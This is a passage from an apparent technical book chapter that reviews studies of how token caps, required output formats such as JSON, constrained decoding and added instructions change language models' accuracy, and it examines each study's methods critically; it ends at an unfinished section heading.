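Cutting reasoning short can sharply reduce accuracy, even on easy problems. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding a median. Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, solved 72.23% of the problems with an average of 6,066 tokens. When the researchers capped its responses at 1,024 tokens, it solved 53.48%. A version trained to reason at greater length fell from 69.54% to 44.33%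 under the same cap.

Most of Phi-4-reasoning's tokens were unnecessary for these tasks, since the ordinary Phi-4, which has no long reasoning training, solved 78.92% of the same problems with an average of 379 tokens. Yet Phi-4-reasoning still lost a quarter of its correct answers under the cap. Its capped responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. The scoring program presumably extracted many of the answers counted as correct from unfinished working.

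A model can use up even a generous token budget before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (November 2026) gave seven open-weight models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. They counted a response as an overflow if it used the whole budget and was still inside the reasoning trace, with no answer.

Most models rarely overflowed on short, simple functions, though NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B did so on 27.7% of them. On harder tasks, several models overflowed more than half the time. Some models also overflowed often when they only had to find an input that would produce a given output, so the length of the required program was not the only cause. Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply as the models got bigger.

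In 94% of the overflows, the trace had fallen into a loop. Twist and colleagues counted a loop only if the repeated passage covered at least 2,000 characters and occurred at least three times. Of the traces that ran past 16,000 tokens but still produced an answer, 99% had no loop. A higher token limit probably would not have helped the looping traces reach an answer, and an extra requirement could hardly have made their results worse, since they produced no answer anyway. The researchers always had the model pick its most probable next token, and they note that a different sampling method might change how often it loops.

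They also forced the reasoning to end at set points between 0 and 28,000 tokens, leaving the rest of the budget for the answer. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. At its best setting, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B scored almost 20 points higher than it did normally, while OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. On the harder programming tasks, the larger Qwen3 models often kept improving when allowed more reasoning tokens. The researchers picked each model's best setting after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would gain less.

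These gains show that when a bare cap cut the model off, the trace often already contained enough to write a working program, and the model only needed to stop reasoning and write it.

### When models reason for longer

Before these studies, Gema, Hägele and colleagues had reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that accuracy fell on some tasks as models reasoned for longer.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats part of that work by generating five answers to each question, sorting them by length and comparing their accuracy. Longer answers were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on questions that combine facts from several documents and on simulated customer service. When the researchers added misleading text that resembled relevant information, longer answers were less accurate on all four tests.

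Short answers tend to be more accurate, but length may be a result of mistakes rather than their cause. A model that makes an early mistake may need a long trace to work through it, whereas one that starts on the right path finishes quickly. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this as a possible explanation. Deliberately changing the length is a better way to test its effect on accuracy than sorting answers by length.

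Mo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers made a model keep reasoning by blocking the marker that ends its thinking. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. *Thinking Long, but Short* reports that accuracy rises at first as researchers extend the reasoning, but that the output then becomes repetitive and accuracy falls.

Effort settings are another way to change the length of reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on questions about what one character thinks another believes, nested up to four levels deep. The model scored 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. On two other tests of social reasoning, effort made almost no difference. Srivastava and colleagues similarly found that o3 scored 97% on basic arithmetic at every effort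 level.

The fall from 83.8% to 69.3% may be partly an effect of truncation. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit, and higher effort would make more responses reach it. Their DeepSeek-R1 results look suspicious because the model's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. English text has roughly four to five characters per token, so a 2,048-token limit would cut responses off at about that length. Truncation may also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when they stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens. The early stop left more than 500 tokens for the answer, so the model may have finished more often.

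Longer reasoning sometimes does little to improve accuracy. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required tracking the exact order of a set of items through many moves. Prompting for longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, while letting the models run a program raised it from 17–42% to 76–94%.

### When there are tokens to spare

Strong models have the most thinking tokens to spare when the problems are easy for them and they have plenty of room to finish. Qwen3-30B used an average of 4,716 thinking tokens on MATH-500, and 92% of them came after the accuracy peak, which was therefore at roughly 400 tokens. A requirement that displaced 1,500 tokens of later checking would probably have little effect on this model's accuracy.

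A model that already reasons briefly has far fewer tokens to spare. On the same problems, gpt-oss-20b used 1,400 tokens on average, with only about 640 of them after its accuracy peaked, too few to cover 1,500 tokens of layout planning. If developers train models to reason more briefly, which would save their customers money, the models will have fewer spare tokens for added requirements. Hard problems also leave a smaller share of tokens to spare. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy peaked after roughly 5,400 of its 8,210 tokens. All of these estimates of spare tokens are too high, because luck inflates the share that comes after the peak.

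A tight hard cap can cut off the answer even when much of the trace is redundant, because the redundant checking comes before the answer. In the clearest case, Phi-4-reasoning used thousands of unnecessary tokens when uncapped, yet scored nearly 19 points lower under a cap.

These conclusions rest mostly on open models with at most 32 billion parameters and on questions whose answers a program can check. Outsiders can't stop a hidden trace partway and force an answer from it, so for the leading closed models they can only vary the effort setting or the cap. None of these experiments included a requirement that competed with the task for tokens. They show how much reasoning a model could lose before its accuracy suffers, but not whether a request for JSON or a bulleted list reduces the reasoning spent on the question. Testing that requires experiments that add the request and leave the question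 unchanged.

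## Experiments that change only the output format

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on the same questions with and without a required format. None of the models wrote a separate reasoning trace, so any reasoning had to go in the visible answer.

The researchers compared three ways of getting structured output. In the loosest, two-pass generation, the model answers in ordinary language and a second call converts the answer. The next method asks for the format in the prompt. The strictest is JSON mode, a kind of constrained decoding that blocks any token that would make the output invalid JSON. On reasoning tasks, stricter methods generally scored lower, while two-pass generation scored almost the same as ordinary-language answers.

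When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before reasoning. This field order hurt its performance, while the JSON syntax itself had little effect.

Some of the largest losses are less informative. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked only for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. But about 60% of Haiku's JSON responses on that test had parsing errors, so bad syntax probably accounts for part of the drop.

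### The format tax in ten models

*The Format Tax* is a much larger version of this experiment. Lee and colleagues tested the six open-weight models whose traces they had analyzed, plus four closed models, using the same four formats as in the trace analysis. The test set had 500 mathematics problems, 198 science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. For reasoning tasks, the required structure had only two fields, one for the reasoning followed by one for the answer.

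Lee and colleagues applied McNemar's test to 144 comparisons of open models on the reasoning tasks with thinking turned off. There was one comparison for each combination of model, task and format, with and without constrained decoding. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and 72 of those were losses. If formats had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would have reached significance by chance, and gains would have been as common as losses.

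Mathematics accounted for 40 of the significant losses, logic for 26 and science for 6. The science set is small, so a loss of a few points there is hard to tell from chance.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, and how many points it gained or lost under a format requirement.

| Model | Freeform accuracy | Format requested in the prompt | Requested and enforced by constrained decoding |
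|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

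Three of the four closed models performed no worse when the prompt merely requested a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is because developers trained these models for structured output or because the models improved in general.

These figures would have been worse with a cruder scoring method. On the mathematics test, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers and 6.6 points when a language model judged them. The program often missed correct answers inside markup. For instance, it marked "10%" wrong when the answer key had "10". About a third of the loss measured with the program was therefore scoring error.

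### The prompt and the decoder

A format requirement can act through the prompt, which changes what the model tries to write, or through the decoder, which changes what it is able to write. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest:

p(next token under the grammar) ∝ p(next token) × [1 if the token is valid, 0 if not]

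Suppose a model would begin its answer with "To" 60% of the time and with an opening brace 1% of the time. If the grammar allows only the brace, the brace's probability rises to 100%. The decoder checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it can make the model produce text it would almost never write otherwise. Many researchers assumed this distortion caused most of the lost accuracy and designed better decoders to correct it.

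Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the prompt the same and switching the constraint on and off. The prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect of some kind, and 36 of those showed it with the prompt alone. Adding examples or a full description of the format to the prompt didn't remove the loss.

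The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues counted a right answer as correct even if its format was broken. That is sensible for measuring reasoning, but a program that needs valid JSON would have rejected many of those answers.

Their best clue to how the prompt does harm is response length. Most formatted responses were shorter than the freeform ones, as the section on traces described. The share of right answers that turned wrong was lowest when the two responses were about equally long and rose above 40% when the formatted one was much shorter or much longer. This fits the idea that a format request cuts the visible working short, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. No second freeform run was done to show how many answers would have flipped anyway, and questions that a model answers inconsistently would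 also produce large differences in length.

### Thinking and two-pass generation

With thinking turned on, the format tax on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared. In 14 of the 18 combinations of open model and task, the average score across formats was within about 2 points of the freeform score with thinking. The largest loss was about 3 points. The model still reads the format request first, but it works out a result in the trace before it starts to fill in the fields.

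A small tax doesn't always mean a good score. OLMo 3 7B's tax on the logic puzzles fell to about 1 point with thinking, but truncation had probably already lowered the freeform score used as the baseline. Turning thinking on significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, 8 of them on logic puzzles.

Thinking didn't reduce the loss in writing quality when models had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 points with it. GPT-5 nano's score fell by 4.8 and 7.9 points, respectively. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores after the researchers removed the LaTeX markup, so the losses came from worse prose rather than the markup itself. A likely reason for the difference between mathematics and writing is that a reasoning trace can contain the complete solution to a mathematics problem,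 whereas the model still has to compose an essay in the required format.

Two-pass generation helped with both reasoning and writing tasks. When models answered without thinking, it significantly improved 42 of the 72 reasoning comparisons and worsened 2. On the writing tasks, it cut Qwen3-32B's loss from 6.8 points to 0.5.

Some of the two-pass gains are too large to come from formatting alone. OLMo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher on the science questions after reformatting than with its original freeform answers. Pure reformatting can't correct a wrong answer, but the second prompt included the task again, so the model could have answered the question afresh or picked an option when its first response had given none. With thinking on, the gains reached 15 points, and each call had its own 8,192-token budget. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from a second attempt, and a fair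 comparison would give the freeform condition one too.

### The spare-capacity explanation

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in Lee's experiments. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Fan reports that the same model lost 36 points.

Fan gave Haiku 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set. With an 82-character prompt to think step by step, it solved 88.7%. With a 1,774-character prompt that required JSON, it solved 52.5%. Besides the solution, the JSON had to include a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, a list of possible pitfalls, a check of every step and an alternative method.

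This long list could do harm even without JSON, so Fan also wrote a 1,280-character prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku solved 80.7% with it. The total loss of 36.2 points therefore splits in two:

- 88.7 − 80.7 = 8.0 points for the extra content
- 80.7 − 52.5 = 28.2 points for putting that content into JSON

Fan had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so the second number may not be a pure format effect. Rerunning the JSON condition with higher caps gave a very different result.

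| Condition | Token cap | Truncated responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

At the lowest cap, 45 of the 49 truncated responses were wrong, which accounts for nearly all of Haiku's errors. This is the clearest case so far of a requirement using up a limited token budget. At 8,192 tokens, the remaining loss is 4.7 points, or about five problems. Fan didn't rerun the prose prompt with the higher cap, so the split between content and format is known only for the tight budget. With the higher cap, Haiku's JSON score exceeded its prose score under the 2,048-token cap, so JSON syntax may not reduce its accuracy at all.

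GPT-4o-mini behaved differently. It scored 62.3% with the plain prompt, 53.7% with detailed prose and 34.3% with JSON, a loss of 28 points from the plain prompt to JSON. None of its responses was truncated, and quadrupling the output cap raised the JSON score by only about 2 points.

Fan calls this "capacity competition", meaning that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks interferes with the mathematics. A simpler possibility is that the model habitually writes answers of a certain length, whatever the cap. GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses averaged 852 tokens and its plain ones 752, so the extra fields had to fit into 100 tokens unless the model cut back its working. Fan's error analysis doesn't show which explanation is right. On the 25 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only with the plain prompt, 8 of its JSON responses had missing reasoning, 8 took a wrong approach and 7 had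 arithmetic errors.

*Capacity, Not Format* claims that a required format hurts performance when the task already takes most of the model's capacity. On GSM8K, where all four models Fan tested scored at least 90% with the plain prompt, JSON changed their scores by no more than 4 points. On the hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with the plain prompt and 88.7% with JSON. Across the harder benchmarks, models that did better on the other tests tended to lose less with JSON.

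Accuracy is a poor measure of spare capacity, though, since Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same with the plain prompt. Fan notes that on problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665. That explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but it uses "capacity" to mean both ability and brevity. Sonnet's immunity to the format tax is also less certain than it seems. In a separate batch, Sonnet scored 93% with the heavy JSON format, but two later repeats gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model, since results in the other conditions stayed stable. If that's wrong, Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, also has a large format tax.

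#### Lighter formats and delayed formatting

Fan then varied the amount of structure. With a light format, which had only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for the plain prompt in the same batch. With the heavy format, it scored 55.3%. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with the light format, 47.1% with a medium one and 36.3% with the heavy one. Lee and colleagues used a light format and a cap of 8,192 tokens, which resolves the apparent conflict over Haiku.

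In another test, the prompt instructed the model to solve the problem in ordinary language before writing the JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for the plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% for the plain prompt.

The experiment doesn't show whether these gains came from delaying the formatting or from reducing it, because the delayed prompt also asked for a much smaller JSON object, with three main fields. Haiku did at least as well when it filled in a light format without any delay. To isolate the effect of timing, the experiment should have used the full 1,774-character structure both with and without the delay.

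#### A small loss in a stronger model

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems. With JSON output, it answered 121 correctly (91.0%), down from 128 (96.2%). Ten answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the format had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

Opus's 4-point drop on graduate-level science questions was also not significant. Combining the two tests gives a p-value of 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results. On 500 much harder mathematics problems, 41 answers got worse and 40 got better. With extended thinking on, the AIME score for JSON output rose to 94.7%.

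This is weak evidence that JSON harms strong models. It also seems to conflict with Fan's rule that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it, since Opus scored well above 90% on AIME.

### A theorem about formats with no room for working

The smallest format Fan tested allowed only the final number. Adding a reasoning field raised GPT-4o's score from 17.0% to 58.7%. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a restriction of this kind limits what any such model can compute, however well it is trained.

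A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it produces each token in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Earlier work showed that a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the input can do the same computation, using simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. The problems that these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

If the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the longest output has a fixed number of tokens, *k*. If each token needs a circuit of depth *d*, the whole answer needs a depth of at most about *k* × *d*, which is constant. The model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

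Deciding whether one town can be reached from another along a network of one-way roads is probably not a problem that can be solved in TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains TC⁰, so a solution in TC⁰ would make the two classes equal, which most computer scientists don't believe. If they are right, no model restricted to "yes" or "no" can answer the question correctly for networks of every size.

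The limit disappears when the output format gives the model room to work before answering. Banerjee and colleagues build on a proof that a model with a fixed number of layers can imitate any ordinary computer program, using one token for each step. Such a model can follow the roads one at a time and write down where it has been. Banerjee and colleagues then show that a grammar that puts the working before the answer keeps this ability and still guarantees a valid answer at the end.

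The theorem covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs, and a JSON object with a free-text reasoning field has infinitely many. It also doesn't apply when the model can write an unconstrained trace before the grammar takes effect. And since it concerns inputs of unlimited size, it doesn't predict whether a particular model will fail on a map of 20 towns. It supports the case against answer-only formats, but it can't explain the 3.9 points in *The Format Tax*, where the models had a field for reasoning.

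*CRANE* lets the model write freely until it produces a marker such as "<<", applies the grammar until the closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. On word problems that required an algebraic expression, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 29% with the grammar applied throughout, 29% with free reasoning and 38% when it switched between the two. Free reasoning produced better ideas but more syntax errors than applying the grammar throughout.

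### Why the studies disagree

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about the prompt and the decoder. Verma gave three open-weight models 200 GSM8K questions with thinking off and repeated each condition five times.

| Model | Freeform | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
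| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models, and enforcing it hurt all three. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the format tax.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and their decoder results for it are fairly close. In *The Format Tax*, enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points beyond the effect of requesting it, compared with 1.2 points in Verma's study. The studies differ more on the effect of the request itself, which lowered accuracy by 8.3 points in *The Format Tax* and raised it by 4.2 in Verma's study. Some of Verma's gain may come from scoring, since JSON makes the final answer easier to find. Elsewhere in the book, three ways of extracting answers from the same freeform GSM8K responses gave scores between 55% and 90%.

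Verma's claim about the decoder therefore rests mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and constrained decoding doesn't always lower that model's scores. In *CRANE*, it raised the model's score from 32.0% to 39.4% on a test of translating sentences into formal logic. The grammar in that test let the model reason in comments. Verma's chapter doesn't give the fields in the JSON schema, so it isn't clear whether Llama had similar room to reason there.

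Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that constraining the decoder had large effects on accuracy in models with at most 3 billion parameters. Models were 19.7% accurate when asked for a JSON answer and 11.0% accurate when forced to follow an answer-only schema. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All of its entries were valid JSON with or without enforcement, but only 48.0% were correct with enforcement, compared with 91.5% without it. One incorrect entry listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

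The calendar task required almost no reasoning, so lack of room for reasoning can't explain that result. All 104 failures involved the meeting's length, which looks more like a problem with one field, or with the software that enforced the schema, than a general loss of ability. Ray warns that one of the other models tested scored differently when a different program enforced the same schema.

At the other extreme, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, covering JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, each counted once at a 5% significance threshold and once at 10%. Two comparisons showed an effect at 5% and three at 10%, while chance alone would produce about one and two, respectively. One of the three was an improvement.

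A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the format had no effect. On a test of computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON. Yuan and colleagues classify this difference as no effect because the test was too small to rule out chance.

#### Easy questions, heavy formats and missing traces

Question difficulty explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4o scored about 94% or more in plain text on three of Yuan's eight tasks, so those tasks had few questions that it could barely answer and might get wrong in another format. Verma also used easy questions, and so did Fan in the GSM8K test that showed almost no effect. But Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points even on easy questions.

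Differences in how much structure the format requires explain more. Yuan and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan's results for GPT-4o agree with theirs when the format is equally light. Even though the problems were hard, the model scored 58.7% in JSON and 56.3% with the plain prompt. It lost about 12 points with the heavy format. The amount of structure can't be the whole explanation, because Lee's open models lost accuracy with a light format.

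Lee and Verma both turned thinking off, so it doesn't explain the dispute over the decoder. But thinking largely determines whether format reduces performance. Almost all of the large losses come from models that had to do their working in the visible answer. With thinking on, the open models Lee tested lost almost nothing on reasoning tasks, and Yuan and colleagues found that format consistently had no effect on OpenAI's o3, which always reasons before it answers.

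Leaving thinking on can also produce a false result if the cap on output length is too low. In Verma's first run, thinking was on and the cap cut off Qwen3-8B's traces before the answer, so Verma measured its freeform accuracy at 27.2% instead of the usual 92% or so.

The most plausible reading is that requesting a light format lowers many open models' accuracy by a few points on hard questions when they have no trace, and that enforcing the format lowers it only slightly further for most models but much further for a few. GPT-5.4 nano is another of those few. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on the mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such problem with JSON.

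The largest drop in accuracy in these studies came from an interface that left no room for written reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model wrote only the call and solved 10% of the hard problems, compared with 60% in plain text. When the tool was optional, the model usually didn't use it and solved 57%.

### When a format helps

A required format can improve answers by stopping a model from answering before it has reasoned. Nemotron 3 Nano often began a freeform answer to a logic puzzle by drawing a table and filling it in before it had worked through the clues. The JSON format made it write its reasoning first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed in 16% of its freeform answers to the puzzles, and a required reasoning field stopped this. Other gains are less impressive, such as SmolLM3 3B's improvement on the science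 questions, where its freeform score had been below the 25% expected from random guessing.

A format may also help when the task is to choose from a fixed list. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suggest it kept the model to the permitted answers. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports that when models extract facts from documents, changing only the format can shift the usual accuracy score by more than 40%, and that no format is best everywhere.

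Constrained decoding is most clearly useful when the syntax is part of the task. In the *CRANE* test of translation into formal logic, 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's unconstrained translations compiled, compared with 86% when a grammar constrained the output. The benefit ends once the model gets the syntax right by itself. In Verma's tests of tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema didn't change how many were correct.

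The effect of constraining the output format also depends on how the model was trained. Schall and de Melo's *The Hidden Cost of Structure* compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that involve writing text.

For questions without a single right answer, the output format can change the content in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests such as "Name a tree". Even in ordinary prose, 94% of the answers to that request were "oak". When the prompt required a structured format, answers became slightly more predictable on average. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the most common answer. The models with the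 most unusual answers in prose changed the most.

The same format can help a model in one subject and hurt it in another within a single benchmark. When Fan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 multiple-choice questions in a JSON format that required an analysis of each option, its score rose by 15 points in law and fell by 13 in physics. Fan argues that comparing the options one by one suits legal questions, while a physics problem needs a derivation from start to finish. Each result comes from a single run of 100 questions.

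## Experiments that add instructions to a task

Besides specifying a format, people ask models to stay under a word limit, use certain keywords, avoid commas or sound encouraging, often all in the same request. The model may then fail at the task, fail to follow the instructions, or both. Many benchmarks check only whether it followed the instructions.

### Instructions that the model had already followed

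Some instructions, such as a demand to fit a long proof into 50 words, make the task itself harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, avoided this problem by adding only constraints that the model's own correct solution had already met.

They gave each model a set of problems and kept the ones it solved. From each correct solution they extracted five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. If the solution had 20 sentences, for instance, the length constraint might ask for at least 18. They then added the constraints to the original problem and had the model solve it again. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of these problems that the model still gets right:

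SustainScore = problems solved both with and without the constraints / problems solved without them

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score of the 21 models, at 91.4%.

| Model | Mathematics | Questions that combine several facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
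| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 69.8% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

One of Claude's failures was on a grade-school problem about three people who own crabs. The constraints included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". Claude correctly worked out that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

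These scores make the constraints look more harmful than they are, because a model doesn't reliably solve the same problem twice. As a control, Qi and colleagues had a language model reword the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of the reworded problems, compared with 91.3% of the constrained ones. So the constraints can account for only about 4 of the 9 points it lost.

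The other five models in this test show a similar pattern. Across all six, rewording lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, and adding the constraints lowered them by another 5.2. Qi and colleagues call the drop from rewording negligible, but it is as large as the effect they want to measure. Some rewordings may have garbled the problem, which would make the reworded baseline too low.

Problem selection probably explains most of the drop from rewording. Suppose a model solves a problem under about half of its possible wordings. The problem enters the test only if the model happens to solve the original version, so rewording can only leave the result the same or make it worse. SustainScore also doesn't count problems that the model fails at first and then solves with the constraints.

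Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't in the rewording test. It lost 3.3 points on mathematics with the constraints, but five of the six models in that test lost more from rewording alone, so the constraints may not have caused its loss. Its 15-point loss on questions that combine several facts is harder to explain by rewording alone. But Claude answered only 45.1% of those questions correctly without the constraints, so many of its right answers may have been unreliable.

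When Qi and colleagues added a single constraint, the 15 smaller models still solved between 87.5% and 90.4% of the mathematics problems they had solved without it, depending on the type of constraint. With all five constraints, they still solved an average of 87.0%. This small difference suggests that the constraints themselves did not cause most of the loss, since five would then have hurt much more than one.

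As the number of required keywords rose from 1 to 16, the mathematics scores of eight models fell quickly over the first five keywords and then also leveled off. The models followed the keyword instructions more than 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems on average. If each keyword used up its own share of the budget, the losses should have kept growing. But the keywords came from a correct solution, so a long list may also have worked as a hint.

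Some responses failed even though their reasoning was correct. In one programming task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and a constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. It renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting". The logic was correct, but the tests presumably used the original name. Conflicts like this may explain much of GPT-4.1 mini's 50.8% in programming. In mathematics, models that write out their reasoning often failed similarly, by giving the right solution in a form the checker rejected.

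Truncation may explain another part of the loss. Qi and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, fewer than Qwen3-32B averaged on the competition problems in the study of labelled traces. The model must have finished every problem in the SustainScore set within the cap before the constraints were added, so truncation would mainly have affected answers that had only just fitted.

### Attention to the constraints

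Qi and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces a new one. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention. Their score is the constraints' share of that set divided by the constraints' share of the whole text. For example, if the constraints make up 10% of the text and 20% of the set, the score is 2.

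In seven models, this score was higher in failed mathematics responses than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning. If so, a requirement can disturb the reasoning without changing its length, but the comparison can't show which came first. The failures may come from harder problems, where attention is distributed differently anyway. A better test would artificially reduce attention to the constraints and see whether more answers were correct.

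### Mathematics with instructions attached

A fairer way to measure how much added instructions lower accuracy is to include the problems that the model got wrong without them, so that gains can offset losses. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did this with 420 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school questions to AIME. Each problem came with one to three instructions that a program could check, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. They tested 23 reasoning models, with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

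| Model | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions | Change (points) | Followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | −2.6 | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | 64.3% | −7.1 | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.1% | 58.6% | −9.5 | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.4% | 57.6% | −13.8 | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 36.4% | −23.3 | 22.1% |
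| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.5% | 67.6% | +2.1 | 15.5% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 23 models, and the average change across all 23 was a drop of 9.4 points. Qwen3-32B solved 11 fewer problems, which could easily be chance, since the models answered with some randomness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B became slightly more accurate, but it followed all of its instructions on only 15.5% of the problems, and a model can avoid losing accuracy to instructions by ignoring them.

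The six models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces lost 14 to 23 points. Some of them also did badly in the SustainScore tests, where the Llama 8B version kept 75.2% of its solved mathematics problems, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.2%. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because s1-32B also learned to reason by imitation and lost only 1.9 points.

For the four models whose results Fu and colleagues broke down by difficulty, the relative loss from added instructions was larger on the grade-school problems than on AIME. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the instructions did harm by using up a limited budget. It also conflicts with Fan's claim, in the experiments on output formats, that a requirement hurts when the task already takes most of the model's capacity. Scoring may be part of the reason, because Fu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if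 it exactly matched the answer key, and an instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks or end it with a fixed phrase could make the answer harder to extract.

#### Whether compliance and correctness compete

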